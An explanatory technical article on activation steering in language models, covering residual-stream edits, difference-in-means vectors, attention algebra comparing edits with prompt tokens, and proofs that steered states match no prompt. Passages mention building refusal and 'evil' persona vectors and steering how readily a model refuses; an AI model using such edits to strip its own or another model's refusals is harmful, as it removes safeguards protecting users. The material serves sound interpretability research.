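# Activation steering of language models and how edited internal states reach generated text

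## How a language model turns internal states into text, and what steering edits

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by editing its internal states while it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Partway through the computation, a program edits a vector (a list of numbers) that the model has just computed, either by adding another vector to it or by removing part of it. The model then continues computing from the edited vector. Researchers have used this to change the topic and sentiment of a text, the language of an answer, and how readily a model refuses a request. How an edit changes the words depends on the steps that turn an internal state into text.

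### From one token to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the computation for the decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Each position in a decoder-only transformer can draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

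Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow its last token. The model looks up "is" in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that appears in much of the early steering work, each of these vectors has 1,600 entries. The looked-up vector is the starting value of the residual stream at this position, a running sum to which every layer adds. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entering layer $\ell$, one layer performs two additions:

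$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation, or hidden state, at that position and layer. It is the thing that steering edits.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to get a query $q = W_Q h$, a key $k = W_K h$ and a value $W_V h$. The query at the current position and the keys at all positions up to it fix the attention weights, and the head's output is a weighted sum of values:

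$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the example, some head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and copy information about the country. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head performs two separable operations. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together determine which positions the head attends to (the QK circuit), and $W_O$ and $W_V$ together determine what it copies from them (the OV circuit).

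The MLP, or feedforward block, processes one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which the first matrix holds a set of pattern detectors and the second holds the vector to add when each detector's pattern is present.

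After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the program samples the next token from them.

Two features of this design matter for steering. The first is that layers only add to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, so what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds on the same property, since attention heads can recover information at a token's position many layers after it was written. A steering vector added from outside persists in the same way. It contributes to the final logits directly, as one of the terms summed in the final activation, and indirectly, through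 what later layers compute from it.

The other feature is layer normalisation, which the equations above leave out. Current models rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention and MLP block. Adding a very long vector therefore shrinks the share of everything else in the next block's input, including what the model had computed from the prompt, without making that input longer.

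### What survives from one step to the next

Once the program has sampled "Paris", it appends the token and runs the whole stack again for the new position. Only the sampled token and the KV cache remain available from the model's computation at "is". The token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The KV cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. It can carry much more information than the sampled token, since GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, stores 153,600 numbers for each token.

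In an unedited model, though, the text determines everything in the cache. The entries for "France" depend only on the weights and on the tokens up to "France". If you delete the cache and run the same text through the model again, you get the same numbers, so the cache only saves recomputation.

An edit breaks that equivalence. If a program adds a vector to the activation entering layer 14 of a 28-layer model at some position, the keys and values at that position change in layers 14 to 28 but not in layers 1 to 13. Later tokens that attend to the position in those upper layers use the altered entries, even if the model samples the same token it would have sampled without the edit. Recomputing the cache from the text alone removes this contribution and leaves only the edit's effect on the choice of tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes the same two channels: a steered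 position influences later positions through attention, and any token that changes becomes part of the context for everything after it. Together, the tokens and their cache entries form the token-level interface between earlier computation and later text.

The model learned to turn internal states into text with only tokens as input. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a large corpus. Later stages also reward whole answers, but the input is still tokens and the reward still attaches to text. Ordinary training never scores an internal state directly. It still shapes internal states, because corrections run backwards through the entire computation, including the stored keys and values. If better information at "France" would have improved the prediction at "is", training adjusts what the layers store at "France". A trained route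 is a path of computation that training has shaped in this way to carry some kind of signal to the output.

### Adding a direction, removing a direction

The most common edit is additive steering. For a steering vector $v$ and a steering strength $\alpha$, the program replaces the activation by

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the trait that $v$ stands for, and a negative one pushes away from it. Directional ablation removes a trait's direction altogether. With $r$ a direction of length one,

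$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r .$$

A two-dimensional example shows how addition and ablation differ. Let $r = (1, 0)$ and take two activations, $(3, 4)$ and $(-1, 4)$. Adding $2r$ shifts both by the same amount, to $(5, 4)$ and $(1, 4)$. Ablation moves both to $(0, 4)$, so the size of the shift depends on where each activation started. Zhu and Zhu therefore treat ablation as an additive update whose coefficient depends on the activation. COAST, another method they test, rotates the activation to a chosen angle with the direction while keeping its length fixed.

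Where does the direction come from? The standard recipe is the difference in means. Collect examples with the trait and examples without it, run both sets through the model, record the activation at a fixed layer and token position, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{with}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{without}} h(x).$$

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) made a vector for "answer in German" by pairing German questions and responses with their English counterparts, reading the activation at the second-to-last token, and averaging the differences. For refusal, he subtracted activations on harmless instructions from activations on harmful ones. Averaging cancels the accidental differences between individual pairs of texts, but not a difference that accompanies the trait in every pair. If the German examples had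 all been more formal than the English ones, the vector would have encoded formality too. A vector can only draw on abilities the model already has. Akar first tried Turkish but dropped it after finding the models' knowledge of the language quite limited.

The recipe makes most sense under the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that human-interpretable concepts correspond to directions in activation space. In Zhu and Zhu's notation an activation is then a sum

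$$h = \sum_c \beta_c\, r_c + \epsilon ,$$

with one unit direction $r_c$ per concept, a coefficient $\beta_c$ for how strongly the concept is present, and a remainder $\epsilon$. Moving along $r_c$ raises $\beta_c$ and, ideally, leaves the other coefficients alone. The hypothesis involves more than the ability to tell German activations from English ones along some line. It also requires that later layers make use of that line, and a difference in means cannot establish this by itself. Only the edit can.

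### Origins

Vector arithmetic of this kind predates current language models. In word embeddings, king minus man plus woman lands near queen, and image researchers added a "smile" direction to generated faces. For text, a 2020 method used a trained classifier to shift activations towards an attribute, and work from 2022 found steering vectors by gradient descent, with a separate optimisation for each vector. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method without this optimisation, called Activation Addition. It runs a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the rescaled difference during a later run. With the love vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

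Three related methods followed within about a year. Inference-Time Intervention (2023), developed independently, works on single attention heads. It trains a linear classifier per head to separate true from false statements, keeps the most predictive heads, and shifts their activations towards the true side. A group that included researchers at the Center for AI Safety introduced representation engineering in October 2023, and VGEL.ME's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* helped explain its "control vectors" to a wider audience. In Akar's summary, this method takes the differences between contrasting prompts at each layer and extracts their main axis of variation by principal component analysis. Contrastive Activation Addition (2024) returned to plain subtraction, averaged over many pairs. Its developers reported less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama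 2. In the comments under their post, *steering llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, readers asked whether fine-tuning on the same data would have done as well. Akar cites one comparison in which mean-difference vectors beat other constructions and another in which the contrastive method proved weaker than early reports suggested. He still uses it because he sees no clear improvement on it.

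### Layer, position, strength, duration

To steer a model, someone has to choose a direction, the layer and token positions at which to apply it, and how strongly and for how long to apply it.

Turner and colleagues tested a "weddings" vector across the layers of GPT-2-XL. It had an effect at the very first layer and peaked at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions turned to weddings, against about 2% without steering, then declined at later layers. This does not quite fit their general remark that middle layers work best, since layer 6 of 48 is early. Few layers remain to process a late edit, while a very early one comes before the model has built up much of the abstract content that the vector represents. Akar edits layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B at once.

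The early steering methods differ in which token positions they edit. Activation Addition edits a subset of the prompt's positions, Inference-Time Intervention edits every position, and Contrastive Activation Addition edits every position during generation. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes ordinary steering as often needing a new edit at each generated token, which can make it less stable. Zhu and Zhu found that editing only a short span, sometimes just the final prompt token, often kept much of the effect.

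Strength is the most delicate of the four, because too little has no visible effect and too much ruins the text. Turner and colleagues typically used coefficients below 15, but a raw coefficient is hard to interpret without the lengths of the vectors involved. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) therefore sets strength relative to the average length of an activation, and reports that the steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) instead compared the steering vector with the change in the activation when the model switches tasks without any edit. In their two test cases, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as that change and produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, respectively. Steering vectors of the same length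 as the change had almost no effect. The two measurements are compatible if activations on different tasks are mostly alike, so that even a large switch of task changes them only slightly.

### The claim that steering has no trained route

Training never presented the model with a vector added from outside. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports experiments that add the vector for a known concept to a model's activations, calls this an "unnatural setting" unlike those of training or deployment. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. It is therefore not obvious how an added vector changes the text, or how well it does so, and the sizes above make this more puzzling.

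Steering may have no trained route to the output. This claim has weak and strong forms, which need separate tests.

The weak form of the claim is that no path in the model arose for the purpose of carrying such edits. This is hard to dispute as a statement about how the weights got their values, because no step of ordinary training involved an edit. But an edit could still travel along a route that training built for something else. Each layer receives a sum that contains no record of which terms came from earlier layers and which from a researcher's program. A difference-in-means vector also consists of averages over activations that real text produced, and training shaped the later layers on that kind of input. It is unclear how far edits follow such routes. The oversized vectors of Shih and colleagues are a reason for doubt, since a state so far from the natural one may reach the output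 by a different path from the one the model normally uses.

The strong form holds that edits cannot reach the output reliably, where "reliably" must mean that the trait appears across many prompts and the rest of the answer stays fluent and correct. The wedding experiment rules out the claim that edits never reach the output. But getting a model to mention a topic is relatively easy, and counting wedding words doesn't measure what happened to the rest of the text. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic continuations, Turner and colleagues lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, while their measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. In LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with very little loss of fluency. The edits reached the output in both models, but they reduced toxicity only modestly and made OPT's text noticeably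 less fluent. The strong form therefore survives only as a claim about how much of the intended change reaches the output and how much else changes with it.

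## The algebra of an edited state inside attention

### Four routes out of an edited position

Suppose a program adds $\alpha v$ to the activation entering layer 14 of a 28-layer model, at one token position. The change can affect the generated text through four routes.

The shortest route is the direct one, where $\alpha v$ stays in the residual stream all the way to the logits. If $e_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$, and $\sigma$ is the number by which the last normalisation divides the activation, the logit of $t$ changes by $\alpha\,(e_t \cdot v)/\sigma$. Only $\sigma$ in this expression depends on the prompt, so the direct route favours the same words in every context. This could explain how a vector makes a model bring up weddings, but it explains a trait such as truthfulness less well, because the right words differ from question to question.

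A longer route passes through the later MLPs at the same position, whose pattern detectors now receive a different input. Later attention heads at that position also compute their queries from the edited activation, so they may collect different information from earlier tokens. The other two routes, the keys and values at the edited position and the sampled tokens, make up the token-level interface.

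The routes open to an edit depend on its position. Within the prompt, the program uses only the last token's logits, so an edit in the middle has to act through keys and values first. An edit at the final prompt token can act through all four routes, and steering throughout generation opens all four again at each new token. Zhu and Zhu's behavioural experiments do not establish which route sustains the effect of a brief edit. An altered internal state might persist, or the changed tokens might be enough by themselves.

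An edit also leaves the keys and values below layer 14 unchanged, whereas a prompt token has entries in all 28 layers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, set out to reduce the storage these entries require. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves layer by layer that the entries of a prompt at the start do not depend on the text that follows. The proof fails for models in which tokens can attend to later tokens, because the prompt's states from the second layer on then depend on the later text.

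### What one head does with an edit

Consider one attention head and one position that reads earlier ones. Give each visible token $j$ a raw weight $w_j = \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and write $u_j$ for its value. Before the output matrix $W_O$, the head computes

$$o = \frac{\sum_j w_j u_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

If we ignore normalisation and position encoding for now, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation at one position shifts the query at that position by $\alpha r_q$, its key by $\alpha r_k$ and its value by $\alpha r_u$, where $r_q = W_Q v$, $r_k = W_K v$ and $r_u = W_V v$.

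The query shift affects what the edited position itself reads. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, expand the product of the shifted query with each key and find that the score of token $j$ changes by

$$\frac{\alpha\,(r_q \cdot k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output, so this term matters only where it differs between positions. If attention is split evenly between two tokens, adding 3 to both scores leaves the split unchanged. Adding 3 to one and 1 to the other makes the ratio of their weights $e^2$, about 7.4, so the split becomes 88% and 12%. The attention weights stay exactly the same if and only if $r_q$ is perpendicular to every difference between two keys.

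Luo and colleagues studied direct edits to queries because this one term then captures the whole effect on the scores. Editing the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, which makes it harder to attribute a result to any one of them. Luo and colleagues also measured how query edits draw attention away from tokens the model relies on.

With normalisation included again, a very large $\alpha$ drives the query towards a fixed vector that does not depend on the token. At moderate strengths, the prompt still affects the query. For example, a steering vector that is perpendicular to the activation and equally long contributes half of the squared length of their sum, so the head forms its query from the two in equal parts. Steering often needs vectors at least this long, so the small-shift picture may describe practical edits poorly.

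The key shift affects how much later tokens read the edited position. Let $q$ now be the query of some later token. The raw weight it gives to the position grows by a factor $e^c$, with $c = \alpha\,(q \cdot r_k)/\sqrt{d}$. If the position had a share $p$ of that token's attention, its new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{c}}{1 - p + p\,e^{c}}.$$

A share of 10% rises to 45% when $c = 2$ and falls to 1.5% when $c = -2$. Since $c$ depends on the later token's query, the same edit can increase one later token's attention to the position and decrease another's.

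The value shift adds $p'\alpha r_u$ to the head's output, so its effect is proportional to $p'$, the attention that the edited position receives after the key shift. When the position gets almost no attention, even a large edit to its value has little effect on that head's output.

The algebra is simpler when the program edits every visible position by the same amount. For any given query, the key shift adds the same constant to all the scores and cancels. The value shift passes through in full because the shares sum to one, so the head's output moves from $o$ to exactly $o + \alpha r_u$ if the query is unchanged. In most current models, position encodings make the effect of a key shift depend on distance, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Still, this case explains why Liu and colleagues describe activation steering as a "query-independent residual offset". The description fits steering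 at every position fairly well, and it fits the direct addition at the edited position. It doesn't fit what later tokens receive from a single edited position, because the share $p'$ depends on their queries.

### What an added prompt token does

A prompt token leaves the existing keys and values alone and adds one more pair. Much of the algebra comes from work on prefix-tuning, a method that trains a few extra keys and values for every layer while the model's own weights stay fixed. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, split the head's output into a part from the original tokens and a part from the prefix. For a single added token $p$, their result reduces to

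$$o_{\text{prompt}} = \big(1 - \lambda(q)\big)\,o + \lambda(q)\,u_p, \qquad \lambda(q) = \frac{w_p}{w_p + \sum_j w_j}.$$

The mixing weight $\lambda(q)$ depends on the query, so a token takes in more of the prompt's value when its query matches the prompt's key more closely. For a prompt made of words, the QK circuit that determines this weight is part of a route the model learned in training.

He and colleagues contrast this with adapters, small trained modules that add their output to the activation without any such weight. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, also distinguishes a prefix, which works through the pretrained attention blocks, from an adapter, which adds vectors directly to the activations. Additive steering is like an adapter in this respect, except that its added vector is constant. The mixture changes the output by $\lambda(q)(u_p - o)$, which shrinks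 to zero as the output approaches the prompt's value, whereas plain addition applies the same push however strongly the trait is already present.

With several added tokens, a weighted average of their values replaces $u_p$, and the query also determines the weights in that average. The number of tokens limits the variety of possible changes, because the added term is a combination of the same few value vectors for every query.

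Within one layer, a prefix cannot change the relative attention given to two original tokens. The ratio $w_i/w_j$ contains no term from the prefix, so the prefix reduces both weights by the same proportion. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove this in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills the model already has, but cannot teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. An edit that shifts the query is more powerful in this one respect, because it can reverse the ranking of two earlier tokens within that layer.

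The restriction weakens in deeper networks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes considerably change the attention patterns of large language models but still perform badly. The single-layer proof is consistent with this because a prefix changes the output of the first attention layer, and the second layer forms its queries and keys from that output. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor performance to competition inside the softmax. If all raw weights are equal, ten prefix tokens get 10% of the attention when there are 90 input tokens, but 0.1% when there are 9,990. A long prefix, in contrast, takes attention away from the input.

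Their remedy adds the prefix's contribution outside the softmax, where it still depends on the query but no longer competes with the input. In few-shot tests, it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points across six settings. This is consistent with their diagnosis, but some of the gain may come from the new module's ability to represent more functions than a prefix can. The result is relevant to steering because it shows that a contribution can depend on the query without competing for attention. An edit stored at an earlier position competes for attention just as a prompt token does, whereas an edit at the current position does not.

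### One edited token in place of a prompt token

A small example with plain numbers as values shows that editing an existing token can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token, but that doing so is difficult.

Two context tokens have raw weights 1 and 1 and values 1 and 0. Add a prompt token of weight 2 and value 4, and the head's output is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 4}{1 + 1 + 2} = 2.25 .$$

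Now remove the prompt token and edit the second context token instead, giving it weight 3 and value $8/3$:

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot \tfrac{8}{3}}{1 + 3} = 2.25 .$$

The outputs agree because the edited token's weight is the sum of the weights of the two tokens it replaces, $1 + 2$, and its value is the weighted average of their values, $(1 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 4)/3$.

A later token has a different query, which still gives the context tokens weight 1 each but gives the prompt token only 0.5. With the prompt, the output is $(1 + 0 + 2)/2.5 = 1.2$. Suppose the edited token's weight also falls, to 1.5, so that it again equals the combined weight of the pair. With the edit, the output is $(1 + 1.5 \cdot \tfrac{8}{3})/2.5 = 2.0$. This is too high because the edited token's value is still $8/3$, while the correct average for this query is $4/3$. The edit combines the two values in fixed proportions,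 whereas each query sets its own proportions when the tokens are separate.

Zhu and Zhu generalise the first half of this example in their theorem on single-token matching. Let $t$ be the last input token and $p$ a prompt token appended after it, with activations $h_t$ and $h_p$. They look for a displacement $\delta$ to add to $h_t$ so that the edited token satisfies the two conditions from the example:

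$$w_t' = w_t + w_p, \qquad u_t' = \frac{w_t u_t + w_p u_p}{w_t + w_p}.$$

The difficulty is that one vector has to set both the key and the value. Moving $h_t$ part of the way towards $h_p$ gives the right value, but it usually gives the wrong weight. The solution uses the kernel of $W_V$, the set of vectors that $W_V$ maps to zero. Adding a vector $z$ from the kernel leaves the token's value exactly as it was and can still change its key. The theorem states that a suitable $\delta$ exists whenever some $z$ in the kernel satisfies $q \cdot W_K z \neq 0$. Explicitly,

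$$\delta = \frac{w_p}{w_t + w_p}(h_p - h_t) + \gamma z,$$

$$\gamma = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\ln\frac{w_t + w_p}{w_t} - \frac{w_p}{w_t + w_p}\, q \cdot W_K (h_p - h_t)}{q \cdot W_K z}.$$

In the example, the edited token's weight must triple, so its score must rise by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Moving two thirds of the way towards the prompt token raises the score by $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.46$, and the kernel vector must add the remaining 0.64.

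The condition is easy to meet for a single head. If a model's activations have 4,096 entries and its value vectors have 128, the kernel of $W_V$ has at least 3,968 dimensions, and the condition fails only if $q \cdot W_K z$ is zero for every $z$ in that kernel. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of $\delta$. When $q \cdot W_K z$ is close to zero for the chosen $z$, $\delta$ has to be very long, which in a real model would trigger the normalisation effects that the proof leaves out.

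### Which later tokens keep the match

The displacement is made for one query. Zhu and Zhu next ask for which other queries $q'$ it still works. Two ratios have to stay the same: the prompt token's weight relative to the last input token's, and the factor by which the edit multiplies that input token's weight. Both do if the change in the query is perpendicular to two vectors,

$$(q' - q) \cdot (k_p - k_t) = 0, \qquad (q' - q) \cdot W_K \delta = 0 .$$

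All other weights can vary freely. In the example, if a query gives the first context token weight 5 and leaves the other weights unchanged, the prompt and the edit both yield $13/8$.

For keys of 128 entries, a query can therefore move in 126 or 127 independent directions without disturbing the match. But the other one or two directions make prompting selective. If a later token divides its attention between the prompt token and the last input token in a different ratio than the first token did, its query has moved along $k_p - k_t$, as the second query in the example did.

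Outside the matching set the outputs may differ, and the size of the difference has a limit. Let $\rho$ be the distance from $q'$ to the nearest query in the set, and $D$ the largest distance between any two of the original values. Then

$$\|o_{\text{steer}} - o_{\text{prompt}}\| \le \min\left\{ D,\ \frac{D\,\big(2\|k_p - k_t\| + \|W_K \delta\|\big)}{4\sqrt{d}}\,\rho \right\}.$$

The bound on the error grows in proportion to the distance until it reaches the full spread of the values. It guarantees that similar queries get similar results, but it can be far larger than the actual error. For the second query in the example, a tighter version from the proof allows an error of about 2.9, while the actual error is 0.8.

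### Longer prompts and more edited positions

Real prompts have many tokens, and most steering edits many positions. The multi-token theorem covers prompts of any length and any number of edited positions, provided they all receive the same displacement. The same construction applies, with the edited tokens together required to have the same total weight and average value as the edited and prompt tokens combined. The same condition on the kernel of $W_V$ guarantees a solution for one query.

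The match is harder to guarantee for other queries. This argument preserves it only if the change in the query is perpendicular to $W_K z$ and to every difference between keys within the combined group of edited and prompt tokens. Each additional token can add a new direction to this list. If keys have 128 entries, a combined group of 128 tokens can supply 128 independent directions, and the theorem then guarantees a match only for the original query. An ordinary system prompt can be that long. Other queries may still match, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

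Zhu and Zhu tested this picture on OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model, with 100 examples. The space of harmless query changes shrank as they added either prompt tokens or steered tokens. This is almost true by definition, because a new token can add key differences but never remove any.

A second test used a prompt of four tokens, with steering applied to one input token and three generated ones. A displacement was fitted so that the two attention outputs roughly agreed at a reference query, and the query was then perturbed. The error was very small at zero distance from the matching set and grew with distance. The test used the model's real attention computation, including the normalisation and position encoding that the theory omits, so the geometry is not just an artefact of the simplifications. However, the perturbations were artificial, so the test does not measure how far the queries of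 actual later tokens stray from the set. In a third test, more prompt tokens or more steered tokens tended to produce larger errors.

One more lemma compares a weak edit at many positions with a strong edit at one. Suppose steering adds $\alpha v$ at every position in a set $P$. To replace this by a single edit $\beta v$ at position $j$ in the set, choose

$$\beta = \alpha\, \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}{w_j}.$$

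If the attention weights stayed at their original values, the two edits would add the same amount to the head's output. With ten positions of equal weight, the single edit has to be ten times as strong as the edit made at every position. If two positions receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, a single edit that replaces edits of strength $\alpha$ at both needs a strength of $4\alpha$ at the first position or $\tfrac{4}{3}\alpha$ at the second. The required strength is inversely proportional to the position's attention weight, so a weaker edit is enough at a position that later tokens attend to heavily.

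The key shift disturbs this equality. The bound on the error is proportional to $|q \cdot r_k|$ and contains a term in $\beta^2$, so the guarantee weakens quickly when steering one position replaces steering very many. Normalisation also complicates the prediction, because making an already long vector ten times longer does not add ten times as much to the value. Even so, when Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 positions with steering one, again over 100 examples, the predicted strength gave the smallest average difference in attention output of the single-position strengths they tried. The right strength depends on the query, however, so no single strength can be exact for every later token.

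### From one head to a whole model

A steering vector added to the residual stream changes the input to every attention head in the layer. Choosing one vector to produce the intended output in all heads leaves much less freedom than choosing it for a single head. In the model with a 4,096-entry residual stream, specifying one head's output imposes 128 conditions on the vector's 4,096 adjustable numbers, while specifying the combined output of all heads imposes up to 4,096.

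Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which an edit can match either one alone but no edit matches both. Both prompted outputs equal $-0.42$. A shared displacement would have to make the two coordinates of the edited activation equal, but the outputs then always stay above $-0.37$. A match can still exist where the heads disagree, because the output matrix $W_O$ sums their contributions, and errors in different heads may cancel. Whether a shared displacement exists therefore depends on the weights and activations.

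They also looked for a link to the steering vectors used in practice. For 100 safety examples, they solved for a displacement across all heads that brought the attention output at the first generated token close to that of a prompted run, then compared it with the difference-in-means vector. The cosine similarity was positive at every layer tested. They call the directions "highly correlated" in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix, which is the safer reading. This gives some support to the idea that a difference-in-means vector moves a token's state roughly as a prompt would. However, the comparison covers one concept in one model, and despite the positive cosine similarity, the vector could still have a large component that does something else.

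The theorems compare two attention outputs at a fixed layer, computed from the same query and surrounding activations. They do not cover the MLPs or token sampling. In principle, one could construct a separate displacement for every layer, but each edit would change the queries and context assumed in the next construction. Zhu and Zhu state that they do not establish a match across a full forward pass or during free generation.

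The assumption of a shared query is already doubtful at the first generated token. With an appended prompt, the model predicts that token from the state at the end of the prompt, whereas with steering it uses the edited state at the last input token, which has a different position and history. Even a perfect match at layer 14 would not make the later tokens' states equal, because prompt tokens also take part in attention in layers 1 to 13. Later tokens therefore reach layer 14 with activations that the prompt has already changed, while an edit at layer 14 leaves activations in those lower layers unchanged unless it changes the sampled text.

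## Whether a prompt could produce the same internal state

Zhu and Zhu start from a prompt and look for an edit that imitates its effect on attention. One can also start from an edit and look for a prompt that puts the unedited model into exactly the steered state. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu argue that almost surely no such prompt exists. If one did, the layers after the edit would be processing a state that ordinary use also produces. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, and they argue that steered activations are among the points it does not reach.

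### Each prompt has a state of its own

The argument builds on a result about unedited models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give the last token different activations. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights that training starts from.

The proof fixes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights $\theta$:

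$$g(\theta) = \| h(s;\theta) - h(s';\theta) \|^2 .$$

A transformer consists of smooth operations such as matrix products, exponentials and normalisation. This makes $g$ real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A curve on a sheet of paper is such a set, and a point chosen at random on the sheet misses it with probability one. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different internal states rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such weights, for instance with an attention head that attends to the first token where the prompts differ. Training preserves the separation, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of weight space but almost never flattens it onto a set of measure zero.

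They also searched 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) for counterexamples and found no two prompts with the same last-token activation in any model they tested.

If every prompt produces different activations, one can in principle recover the prompt from them, and the algorithm SipIt does this. It needs the activation at every position of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the recorded activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each following position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

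### Where steering lands

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5000}$ prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. Because this number is finite, the internal states that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove three results about adding a vector to the activations at all positions.

Adding a random vector to an activation almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. This case is easy to prove because prompts produce activations with only finitely many differences between them, and the vector would have to equal one of those differences.

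A difference in means comes from the model's own activations, so it is not random in this way. If each contrast set held a single prompt, adding the vector to the activation of one would give exactly the activation of the other, which is a reachable state. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts per set and show that a match again has probability zero. Their proof also assumes that the contrast sets contain prompts of different lengths and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. The second assumption is doubtful for chat models, whose prompts all open with the same formatting tokens. The proof may be repairable, since a token that both sets share tends to cancel in the subtraction.

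In the last result, the vector is chosen to make one activation match another. Anyone with access to the model can do this by subtracting the first activation from the second and adding the difference to the first. But the two runs almost surely diverge again at the next position because their earlier tokens still differ. To imitate steering throughout an answer, a prompt would have to produce a matching activation by coincidence at every token.

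### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used a refusal vector and a vector for an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

They first ran SipIt on the steered activations. It recovered the prompts from natural activations in every model, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. This was nearly inevitable, because at the first position a model has only as many natural states as its vocabulary has tokens, roughly 128,000 for the Llama 3 models, and the algorithm never tests longer prompts, which might produce a state closer to the steered one.

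What they found when they forced a choice is more informative. They took the nearest token at each position and so reconstructed the closest prompt of the same length. In most cases it was the original prompt, and in the rest it differed at a few positions. When they ran these reconstructions without an edit, the models gave their normal, unsteered answers. A short calculation shows what this implies about the vectors. Let $h$ be the natural activation and $c$ the activation that some other token would have produced. The steered point $h + \alpha v$ lies closer to $c$ than to $h$ only if

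$$\|c - h\|^2 < 2\alpha\, v \cdot (c - h).$$

If $c - h$ has any positive component along $v$, a large enough $\alpha$ will satisfy this condition. The reconstructions stayed near the original prompt even at high strengths, so swapping one token for another must move the activation very little in the direction of these steering vectors. A longer text might still move it further.

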